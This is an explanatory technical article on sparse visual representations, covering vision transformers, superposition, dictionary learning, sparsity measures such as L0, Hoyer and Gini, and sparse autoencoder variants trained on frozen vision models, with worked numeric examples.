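# Sparse visual representations learned in training and sparse autoencoder features from vision models

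## Vision encoders, features and dictionaries

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other programs can use to classify the image, find similar ones or describe it in words. The numbers work well for these purposes, but a person often cannot tell what a single number stands for. Researchers who study sparse visual representations try to make the numbers easier to interpret. In a sparse vector, almost all entries are zero, and researchers hope that each of the few non-zero entries will correspond to something a person could name, such as fur, a wheel or lettering.

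Researchers obtain sparse visual representations in two ways. Some train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activations of an already trained encoder. The SAE reconstructs each activation vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Others train the encoder itself to produce a sparse representation, either by keeping few coordinates active or by splitting the image into a few concepts and their locations. Both approaches draw on dictionary learning, which predates today's deep networks.

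### How a vision transformer represents an image

Most of this work uses a vision transformer (ViT) as the encoder. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a network design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible.

A standard input measures 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The ViT cuts it into 196 patches (14 rows of 14), each 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed width, which also happens to be 768 in the common "Base" size (the "Large" size uses 1,024). The network adds a learned position embedding to each vector so that later layers have information about where the patch was in the image. It also puts a learned vector, the CLS token, at the front of the sequence.

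Twelve layers then process the 197 vectors. In each layer, a self-attention step updates every token with a weighted combination of information from the others, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token instead of replacing it, and interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The ViT outputs 196 patch tokens and the CLS token, which summarizes the whole image.

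The patch tokens alone contain 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers, as many as there are colour values in the original image. At this size, the network re-encodes the image without reducing the number of values. Each patch token carries information about its own square and whatever attention has brought in from other tokens.

### What the training objective rewards

With the same architecture, the 768 numbers can represent different things depending on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Three losses matter for what follows.

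Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each encoder produces one vector per item, and a linear map projects the vectors into a shared space. For a batch of N pairs, the training program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. A cross-entropy loss, applied once over the texts for each image and once over the images for each text, raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The loss acts on one vector for the whole image, and encoding visual detail that captions never mention does little to reduce it. Because images and texts share a space, CLIP can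 classify images by comparing them with the written names of the classes, without further training. This is called zero-shot classification.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes DINO, a method that trains a vision model without captions or labels. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network with the same architecture while the two process different crops of the same image. The teacher receives only two large crops, at 224 × 224 pixels. The student receives these and several small ones, at 96 × 96, so it has to predict the teacher's output for most of the image from a small part of it. Each network outputs a probability distribution over K values, and the student minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution and its own. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's.

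The student and teacher would also match perfectly if both always gave the same constant output, so DINO applies two operations to the teacher's output to prevent this collapse. Centring adds a bias term, updated from batch averages, so that no single dimension dominates. Sharpening keeps the distribution from flattening out. The loss thus rewards an invariant description, one that stays the same when the crop moves. The loss acts on the CLS token, and that token's attention maps in the last layer trace the outlines of objects, even though no outlines were supplied in training. Later work often uses DINOv2, which *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes as DINO's direct successor.

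The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing missing parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed a random 75% of the patches and ran the encoder on only the remaining 49 of 196. Removing so many matters because a network could fill a few small gaps by continuing the neighbouring texture. A lightweight decoder receives the encoded patches, with placeholder vectors at the empty positions, and outputs pixel values for the missing patches. The loss is the mean squared pixel error on those patches. After training, only the encoder is kept.

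Here the patch tokens hold most of the information, and they have to preserve where things are and what they look like in detail. Such a representation is equivariant, meaning that it changes along with the image, and it is harder to read out. With a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen features, He and colleagues reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a ViT-Large, against 84.9% when they fine-tuned the whole network. Caron and colleagues report 78.2% for a linear classifier on DINO features from the smaller ViT-Base. The gap also matters for dictionary methods, because they too assume that features are represented linearly.

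### Why single neurons are hard to read

In this field, a feature usually means a coordinate or direction of a representation whose activation researchers interpret as the presence of something in the image. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that intervening on the activation should change the model's behaviour in a way that matches that interpretation.

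It would be most convenient if each feature had its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal ImageNet classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red, another for a left-facing curve and another for a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close, such as the many recognisable curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated things, so an explanation that names only one of those things is wrong about the rest.

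The individual coordinates of a ViT's tokens are hard to interpret for a more basic reason. Training has some incentive to align features with coordinates in layers that apply an activation function to each coordinate separately, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for such layers. A transformer's residual stream gives no such incentive, because one could apply an invertible linear transformation to its vectors, undo it in the weights that follow, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. So even if every feature had its own direction, a single coordinate of a patch token need not mean anything.

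Under the superposition hypothesis, a network could store far more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions exactly at right angles, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The features would interfere somewhat, because one active feature would look like a faint activation of others.

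Suppose two neurons represent three invented features, each with a direction of length 1 at 120 degrees to the other two: wheel at (0.5, 0.87), fur at (−1, 0) and lettering at (0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is polysemantic, because an image with only a wheel and an image with only lettering both set it to 0.5. A feature that appears alone can still be recovered. The dot product of the wheel image's vector with each direction is 1 for wheel and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the false values. This procedure is less accurate when features appear together. A wheel and lettering give (1, 0), from which it recovers each at half strength. All three features add up to (0, 0), the same vector as for an image that contains none of them.

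Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in small networks that compress a list of feature values x to h = Wx and then try to recover it. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. For a purely linear network with equally important features, the loss behaves like

L ~ Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum is the loss from features that the network fails to represent, and the second is the loss from interference. For the triangle above, the first sum is 0 and the second is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. A network that drops one feature and keeps the other two at right angles has a total loss of only 1, so representing all three at full length is worse. With a ReLU at the output, negative overlaps add no loss as long as only one feature is active at a time, and the triangle's loss falls to zero.

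Training confirmed that the number of features a network stores depends on how rare they are. The networks had two dimensions and were trained on five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% they stored all five, as a pentagon. Natural images plausibly resemble the rare-feature case, since most positions in a picture contain no curve or dog's head.

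Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition also need not be the whole explanation for polysemantic neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats it only as a possible cause of some of them. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that chance collisions at initialisation can produce polysemantic neurons even in a network with more neurons than features.

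### Dictionary learning, from image patches to activations

Someone who knew the three directions of the triangle could translate activations back into features. Dictionary learning tries to find such directions from the data alone. It approximates a table of activations by a product:

activations ≈ code × dictionary

The dictionary is a set of directions, called atoms, that all images share. The code lists how much of each atom goes into a given activation. Without further rules, more than one code can describe the same activation. In the triangle, (1, 0) equals one part wheel plus one part lettering, but it also equals minus one part fur. Choosing the code with the fewest atoms would give the second description, which is wrong, while forbidding negative amounts gives the first.

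Both rules have a history in the study of images. In work from 1996 and 1997, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding of natural images as a model of the simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to bars at a particular place, orientation and size. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning*, give the objective. For image patches xᵢ, it looks for a dictionary W and codes hᵢ that minimise

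(1/n) Σᵢ [ ‖xᵢ − Whᵢ‖² + Σₖ ρ(hᵢₖ) ]

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active entries, for example through their absolute values. The model allows more atoms than pixels, but each patch may use only a few of them, and different patches use different ones. An algorithm alternates between improving W and improving the codes. On patches of 12 × 12 pixels from ten photographs of trees, rocks and mountains, the learned atoms looked like small edges and bars. The edges resulted from the statistics of the photographs and the sparsity penalty, and were not specified in advance.

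Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung presented in 1999, allows no negative numbers. Its atoms therefore cannot cancel one another, and they tend to represent parts of the input. *Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) cites NMF among its precedents for sparsity in a modern encoder.

Researchers moved from pixels to network activations while trying to explain classifiers. Kim and colleagues had represented a concept as a direction in activation space, but people had to collect example images for every concept. Ghorbani and colleagues removed that labour with ACE, which clusters the activations of image segments and takes the cluster centres as concepts. The later methods ICE and CRAFT used NMF instead of clustering. SAEs came from work on language models, where, according to Barez and colleagues, they made it possible by mid-2024 to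 extract features from networks with billions of parameters.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that these methods solve one problem under different constraints. Let A be the table of activations, with n rows (one per image or patch) and p columns. Let U hold the codes, n × k, and V the dictionary, p × k, with one atom per column. Each method then computes

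(U*, V*) = arg min ‖A − UVᵀ‖²

where the double bars stand for the sum of squares over all entries of the table. The methods differ in what they allow U and V to be. The last two columns below give measurements by Fel and colleagues on ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | Constraint | Relative reconstruction error | Zeros in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
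| k-means (ACE) | each row of U contains a single 1, otherwise zeros | 0.66 | 95% |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | VᵀV = I, so atoms stand at right angles | 0.54 | 0% |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0 | 0.57 | 44% |
| SAE | U = ψ(A), ‖U‖₀ ≤ K | not tested | not tested |

K-means assigns each activation to exactly one concept, so it can't represent a picture of a dog on a sofa as dog plus sofa. PCA reconstructs best, as theory predicts, but every atom takes part in every code. It also captures variation, so in a set of dog pictures it can miss the dog's head, which is present in all of them. NMF lies between the two, and its tradeoff looks favourable. Its error was 0.03 higher than PCA's, but 44% of its code was zero. On EfficientNetV2, another convolutional classifier, the extra error was also 0.03, and 68% of the code was zero.

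NMF approximates activations with a product of non-negative matrices, so it cannot reproduce negative values. It therefore suits layers that end in a ReLU, but not ViT tokens, which contain both positive and negative values. SAEs can reconstruct both. In the last row of the table, ψ is a neural network that computes the code from the activation, and ‖U‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in U, which can be at most K. SAE variants differ mainly in how they impose this limit. The dictionary may have many more atoms than the activations have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis requires. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) say SAEs are popular because they can be trained with ordinary gradient descent and extend to data outside the training set.

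### Extracting sparsity or building it in

All four methods are post-hoc. They start from a table A of activations from a trained model and leave the model unchanged, which is necessary when the goal is to understand an encoder already in use. However, the code only approximates the activations, and what counts as a feature depends partly on the constraint. From the same activations, k-means returns cluster centres and PCA returns axes of variation. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) argues more generally that unsupervised methods of this type differ only in their constraints.

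A sparsely trained encoder, whose output becomes sparse during training, doesn't need a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to approximate its representation, because later programs use the sparse code directly. But it requires a new training run and doesn't explain existing encoders. Many researchers have also expected sparse training to reduce accuracy. Qin and colleagues describe this belief as a main reason for the turn to methods applied after training, and they dispute it based on their own comparison with SAEs. They also point to proofs that contrastive learning with non-negative outputs is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which would bring these encoders under the same formula.

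## What "sparse" means for an image representation

Researchers call both SAE codes and the outputs of encoders trained for sparsity "sparse", but they often mean different things. The word can refer to how few coordinates are active in a vector, how few images activate a feature, how few vectors describe an image, or how small a region of the image a feature responds to. A representation can have one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own measure.

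### Four properties and their measures

The most common measure is L0, the number of non-zero entries in a vector x with d coordinates:

‖x‖₀ = #{i : xᵢ ≠ 0}

Dividing L0, written ‖x‖₀, by d gives the share of active coordinates. Papers disagree on whether a higher sparsity figure means more active coordinates or fewer. Qin and colleagues list the sparsity of an ordinary dense CLIP model as 100%, while Kuang and colleagues use 1 − ‖x‖₀/d, which is zero for a dense model. In *Prisma*, a paper on a software toolkit for interpreting vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that SAEs on vision models have a higher L0 than SAEs on language models. They describe this as "lower sparsity" in the abstract and as higher sparsity in a section heading.

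Activation density concerns a single feature across many images. For feature j and N images, it is

densityⱼ = (1/N) · #{n : xₙⱼ > τ}

where xₙⱼ is the activation of the feature on image n and τ is a threshold, often zero. Neuroscientists distinguish the same two properties. In the terms of *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), a brain area has population sparsity if few of its neurons fire at a given moment, and lifetime sparsity if each neuron fires rarely. In recordings from the primary visual cortex of macaques, only about 0.5% of neurons responded to a given natural picture, and each neuron responded strongly to less than 0.5% of the pictures.

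In a table with one row per image and one column per feature, L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a row, and density (with τ = 0 and no negative entries) is the share of non-zero entries in a column. The average density equals the average L0 divided by d, but individual densities can vary widely. Suppose a code has 1,000 features and every image activates ten, so L0 is always 10. Each feature might respond to 1% of the images, or the same ten features might respond to every image and the other 990 to none. Trained SAEs are usually closer to the first case. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that the vast majority of latents rarely fire in SAEs trained on DINOv2's tokens.

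Token count is the number of vectors that describe one image. A standard ViT has 196 patch tokens. Zhao, Kiblawi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization*, present STELLAR, an encoder that describes an image with r concept tokens, 16 by default. These tokens are the rows of a semantic matrix S, of size r × d. A localisation matrix L, of size n × r, holds the weight of each token in each of the n patches. The patches are then represented by the product

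Z = LS

Every row of Z is a weighted average of the r concept tokens. Z has the same size as an ordinary table of patch tokens, but its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most r. With 16 concept tokens, all 196 patch vectors lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions, even though each vector has 768 coordinates.

Locality describes how much of an image a feature's activation covers. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, who found that it predicts how well people understand a model's features, measured it with a formula by Patrik Hoyer:

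H(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

Here x is a heatmap of the feature's activation with n pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. If k pixels are equally active and the rest are zero, ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂ equals √k, so H is 1 when a single pixel is active and 0 when the whole map is uniform. On a map of 14 × 14 patches, a feature that is equally active in a quarter of the patches and zero elsewhere has H = (14 − 7)/(14 − 1) = 0.54. Colin and colleagues averaged H over each feature's nine most activating images and then over a model's features. The same formula applied to a vector of feature activations measures how few coordinates are active.

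### Why training uses L1 and Lp penalties

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 directly. When an entry shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, L0 stays the same, and it changes only when the entry reaches zero, so the gradient gives no information about which way to go. Exact minimisation is also NP-hard, as Kuang and colleagues note, which means that no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently. Researchers therefore penalise quantities that approximate L0:

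L1: ‖x‖₁ = Σᵢ |xᵢ|

Lp: ‖x‖ₚᵖ = Σᵢ |xᵢ|ᵖ, with 0 < p < 1

The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1. The first has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 1, while the second has an L0 of 4 and an L1 of 2. Both measures are lower for the first vector, but the gap is smaller for L1. If the penalty is the sum of |x|^p over the entries, then with p = 0.5 it is 1 for the first vector and 2.83 for the second. As p approaches zero, the second vector's penalty approaches 4, which is its L0.

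L1 also produces exact zeros. Its slope has the same size for every non-zero entry, so it pushes an entry of 0.01 toward zero as hard as an entry of 10. With a squared penalty, the push weakens as the entry shrinks, so small non-zero values tend to survive. L1 is convex, which makes it easier to optimise, and on a bounded range it is the closest convex function to L0 that stays below it. But it also shrinks the large entries that ought to remain. According to work that Kuang and colleagues cite, Lp penalties can give sparser and less biased solutions under suitable conditions, but they are not convex, which makes them harder to optimise.

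The L1 norm can be a good penalty but a poor measure of sparsity, because halving every entry of a vector halves its L1 norm without changing the number of non-zero entries. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) checked fifteen measures against six criteria. Three of these are that rescaling a vector should not affect its sparsity, that appending a copy of the vector to itself should not affect it either, and that appending zeros should make the vector sparser. The number of non-zero entries fails the last two, because a copy doubles it and extra zeros leave it unchanged. The share of entries that are non-zero satisfies both.

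Only the Gini index, known from studies of how unequally wealth is distributed, satisfied all six criteria. With non-negative entries sorted from smallest to largest, it is

G(x) = 1 − 2 Σₖ (x₍ₖ₎/‖x‖₁) · (d − k + ½)/d

If m of the d entries are active and equally large, G equals the share of zeros, 1 − m/d. But papers on vision features mostly report L0, which is easier to understand and which a TopK SAE controls directly.

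### One image in four representations

The measures differ widely even for a single 224 × 224-pixel image. The patch tokens of an ordinary ViT-B contain 150,528 numbers, almost all of them non-zero.

Colin and colleagues trained SAEs on the patch tokens of several ViTs. For the Base-size models, each SAE had 7,680 latents, and a TopK rule kept only the 38 most active for each patch. The codes for an image's 196 patches have 196 × 7,680 = 1,505,280 positions, ten times as many as the dense representation, but only 196 × 38 = 7,448 are non-zero.

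Sparse CLIP, the sparsely trained encoder by Qin and colleagues, uses a larger network (ViT-L/14) and produces one vector of 55,296 entries for the whole image. In the sparser of its two versions, an average of 344 entries are active on ImageNet. The count is so low partly because the vector does not have separate entries for each patch of the image.

With 16 tokens, STELLAR represents an image with a 16 × 768 semantic matrix and a 196 × 16 localisation matrix. Together they contain 12,288 + 3,136 = 15,424 numbers, about 90% fewer than the dense representation. Essentially none of these numbers is zero, because the design doesn't set entries of the semantic matrix to zero and a softmax makes every weight in the localisation matrix positive.

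| Representation | Vectors per image | Positions | Non-zero entries | Share non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ViT-B | 196 | 150,528 | about 150,528 | about 100% |
| TopK SAE, K = 38 | 196 | 1,505,280 | 7,448 | 0.49% |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 1 | 55,296 | about 344 | 0.62% |
| STELLAR, 16 tokens | 16, plus the localisation matrix | 15,424 | about 15,424 | about 100% |

Calling one image representation "sparser" than another is meaningful only if one names the quantity being compared. STELLAR uses few tokens, each with dense coordinates, while an SAE on patch tokens keeps as many vectors as the original ViT but has few active coordinates in each. The SAE has a smaller share of non-zero entries than Sparse CLIP, but far more of them in total. The SAE and STELLAR need almost the same amount of storage, since each non-zero SAE entry must be stored with its position as well as its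 value. This makes 14,896 numbers per image for the SAE, plus a dictionary that all images share.

Which quantity matters depends on the use. A short list of active features makes a representation easier to read, provided that each feature has a stable meaning. A low token count helps when a language model receives images as tokens, which Zhao and colleagues suggest as a future use for STELLAR.

None of the counts in the table determines locality. In the SAE, the same 38 latents could be equally active in all 196 patches, or 7,448 different latents could each be active in a single patch. Both cases have 38 active latents per patch and 7,448 non-zero entries in total. But H, computed over the map of patches for each active latent, would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

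### Where the counts mislead

Very small values can make L0 almost useless. A vector of 768 entries in which 20 are equal to 1 and the rest to 0.0001 has an L0 of 768, the same as a fully dense vector. Counting only entries above 0.001 gives 20, but the result then depends on the threshold, a dependence that Hurley and Rickard consider undesirable. The Gini index needs no threshold. It is 0.970 for this vector and would be 0.974 if the small entries were exactly zero.

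STELLAR's localisation matrix may be close to sparse even though L0 counts every entry. Its softmax divides the cosine similarity between a patch and each concept token by a temperature of 0.06 before exponentiating. If a token's similarity is 0.5 lower than the best match's, its weight is e^(−0.5/0.06) ≈ 0.00024 times the best match's weight. To show where a token applies, Zhao and colleagues threshold the weights at 1/r, the weight each token would have if all contributed equally.

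A feature can also be active on every image. Its density is then 100%, but it adds only 1 to each image's L0, which is hard to notice among 344 active features. If it always responds with the same strength, it cannot help to tell images apart. Colin and colleagues excluded features active on more than 10% of patch tokens, which removed about 7 to 90 candidates per model. This limit is about twenty times the average density in their SAEs, where a latent is active on 0.49% of patches on average. Dense features may still carry information through how strongly they respond, so high density alone does not show that a feature is useless.

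Dead features, which never activate, make a code look sparser without making it easier to read. Adding 7,680 dead features to an SAE with 7,680 working ones would halve the share of features active on each image without changing which ones are active. Colin and colleagues found few dead features in their SAEs, between 0% and 2.5%. However, a feature that appears dead may activate on other images. Qin and colleagues tested an SAE from the Prisma toolkit on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and on 800,000 images from MetaCLIP, a large collection of captioned images from the internet. On ImageNet, 45.1% of its features were active, compared with 54.8% on the MetaCLIP subset, so at least about 9.7% of its features responded to MetaCLIP images but not to ImageNet images.

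### Counting over patches, images and datasets

The sum of L0 over patches depends on how finely the model divides the image. DINOv2 uses 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so with the same limit of 38 latents per patch, the total rises from 7,448 for 196 patches to 9,728. An average per patch avoids this, but it doesn't measure how many different features an image activates. One can count these by pooling the codes, for example by taking each latent's highest activation over all patches. With 196 patches, the pooled vector has an L0 of 38 if all patches activate the same latents and up to 7,448 if no two patches share any.

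An SAE can also work on a single summary vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes SAEs trained on CLIP's CLS token with K = 20. Sparse CLIP's 344 is dense compared with 20 active latents for the whole image, but very sparse compared with the patch-level SAE's 7,448 entries.

The choice of unit also affects comparisons between vision and language. Joseph and colleagues report more than 500 active latents per patch for SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32, compared with 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2 Small. One possible explanation they give is that this CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 processes up to 1,024 tokens. At 500 per patch, an image has about 25,000 active entries in total. Spread over 1,024 tokens, that would be about 25 per token, which is within the range for GPT-2 Small.

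They apply similar arithmetic to an SAE on the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. This SAE has 122,631 active latents for one CLS token, which they convert to 479 per patch and then to about 120 at the scale of language tokens. The conversion makes sense for comparing total activity per input, but someone trying to read the CLS token's code still has 122,631 active latents to interpret.

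Averages over patches also hide variation within an image. According to *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), the average L0 of a patch depends on its position, even in layer 11. This can happen when an SAE uses an L1 penalty, which lets the number of active latents vary. TopK removes this variation by setting the same limit for every patch, whether it shows plain sky or fine detail.

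L0 also depends on the dataset. The table below shows averages per image from the comparison by Qin and colleagues.

| Model | L0 on ImageNet | L0 on the MetaCLIP subset |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse CLIP | 468.5 | 385.5 |
| Sparse CLIP, sparser version | 344.3 | 281.2 |
| Prisma SAE on the CLS token | 916.0 | 1,007.9 |

Both versions of Sparse CLIP have a lower L0 on MetaCLIP than on ImageNet, while the SAE has a higher one. The SAE has 2.7 times as many active features as the sparser version of Sparse CLIP on ImageNet and 3.6 times as many on the MetaCLIP subset. Sparse CLIP was trained on MetaCLIP and the Prisma SAE on ImageNet, so each model has a lower L0 on the kind of data it was trained on. That may explain the difference, although three models are too few to establish it. Qin and colleagues also list the sparser version's share of active coordinates as 0.47%, or about 260 entries, which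 doesn't match its L0 on either dataset. An L0 value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which dataset it was measured on.

### Sparse codes that mean nothing

Random numbers can be as sparse as a learned code. Suppose that a program ignores the image, draws each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and sets negative values to zero. From a more general result by Kuang and colleagues, the expected number of active coordinates is

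E‖x‖₀ = d · Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below μ/σ. With μ/σ = −2.5 and the 55,296 coordinates of Sparse CLIP, this gives 55,296 × 0.0062 ≈ 343 active entries, almost exactly the 344 of the trained model. Each coordinate is active on about 0.62% of images, so activation density is low too. Yet none of the coordinates stands for anything in the image.

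This code would fail any test that compares it with the images, but partly random codes can score almost as well as trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. In a separate experiment on synthetic data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

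*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on a transformer with random weights and on a fully trained one. One proposed explanation is that the input data already have a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. In that case, the features could reflect real patterns in the data without revealing anything the network had learned.

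## Sparse autoencoders trained on frozen vision models

Because the vision model is frozen, researchers can run it once over a large set of images, save its activations and train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on those alone.

### Choosing the activations

Researchers first pick a layer of the vision model. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP's ViT-B/16 and compared the most active latents on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. At layer 11 of 12, these latents responded to the bridge itself. At layers 5 and 8 they responded to its triangular shape, and at layer 2 they were harder to interpret. One picture can't establish a general pattern, but most of the studies below use a late layer.

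Researchers also choose which tokens to use. ImageNet's 1.2 million training images yield 1.2 million CLS tokens but about 235 million patch tokens. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 million patch vectors in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used only CLS tokens in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. CLS codes have fewer active latents. In the experiments by Lim and colleagues, an SAE trained on CLIP's CLS token had 25 active latents on average, while one trained on all tokens had 149 per token. But patch codes show where a feature appears in the image, because researchers can colour each patch by how strongly a latent responds to it. Most patch SAEs encode every token separately, although some newer designs group neighbouring patches.

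### Encoding, sparsifying and decoding

For an activation x with d coordinates and an SAE with m latents, the computation has three steps:

a = W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc

z = σ(a)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a bias b_dec, which usually starts near the average activation, and computes one number per latent. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the latent's atom, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

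L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

where S is a sparsity penalty and λ its strength. Some variants leave out the penalty and rely on σ alone. Stevens and colleagues rescale every atom to length 1 after each update. Without this rule, training could halve the code and double the atoms, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

Classical sparse coding searches for the best code for each input. An SAE instead computes a code with a single linear layer followed by σ, which is much faster but less exact.

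To judge the reconstruction, researchers often report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over all test activations, and x̄ is their mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always outputs the mean has an FVU of 1. Many papers report R² = 1 − FVU instead.

### An example with four latents

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and an SAE has four latents, with these invented meanings and atoms:

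- fur: (1, 0, 0)
- wheel: (0, 1, 0)
- lettering: (0, 0, 1)
- sky: (−2/3, −1/3, −2/3)

The rows of the encoder equal the atoms. The encoder bias b_enc is zero, and the decoder bias b_dec is (1, 1, 1), the mean of the three patches below. A ReLU sets negative activations to zero, then a TopK rule with K = 2 keeps the two largest.

| Activation x | x − b_dec | After ReLU (fur, wheel, lettering, sky) | After TopK | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean |
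|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 1) | 1 | 14 |
| (2, 1, 4) | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 4) | 0 | 10 |
| (−3, −1, −3) | (−4, −2, −4) | (0, 0, 0, 6) | (0, 0, 0, 6) | (−3, −1, −3) | 0 | 36 |

The FVU is 1/60, or about 0.017. With K = 1, the first patch would also lose the wheel, and the second would lose the fur. The squared errors would then be 5, 1 and 0, and the FVU would rise to 0.10.

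### How the variants impose sparsity

The oldest design combines a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the entries that should stay. For an atom of length 1 at right angles to the other active atoms, the loss from one latent is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, the first patch's code becomes (2, 1, 0, 0). The same two latents are active as under TopK, but their values are too small, so the squared error is 3 instead of 1.

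Two variants avoid this by computing whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. A Gated SAE uses one set of weights for the first and another for the second. A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold θ for each latent, sets values below it to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. With θ = 1.5 for all latents, the first patch would again have the code (3, 2, 0, 0), without shrinkage. The threshold has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximation.

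TopK needs no sparsity penalty, but it sets the same limit on the number of active latents for every input. In the example, the first patch needs three latents and the sky patch needs one. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed in 2024, applies the limit to a whole batch. For three patches and K = 2, it keeps the six largest activations overall. The example has six positive activations, so BatchTopK would keep them all and reconstruct every patch perfectly, still with an average of two latents per patch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so an image's code doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

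Matryoshka SAEs are trained to produce several reconstructions at once. Bussmann and colleagues nest the dictionaries, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) instead nest the limits on how many latents can be active. Their SAE reconstructs each CLIP embedding with its largest activation, then with its two largest, four largest and so on up to the full dictionary, and training minimises a weighted sum of the errors. After training, they drop the limit and use only the ReLU, so the number of active latents can vary between images.

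They trained these SAEs on captioned images from the internet and tested them on ImageNet. The table shows results for dictionaries of 6,144 latents on CLIP ViT-L/14. "Same prediction" is the share of images for which a linear classifier predicts the same class from the reconstruction as from the original embedding.

| SAE | Zeros in the code | FVU | Same prediction | Dead latents in training data |
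|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.003 | 65% | 0.004 | 99.4% | 0 |
| TopK, K = 64 | 95% | 0.172 | 93.0% | 335 |
| TopK, K = 256 | 90% | 0.011 | 98.7% | 296 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 75% | 0.002 | 99.5% | 22 |
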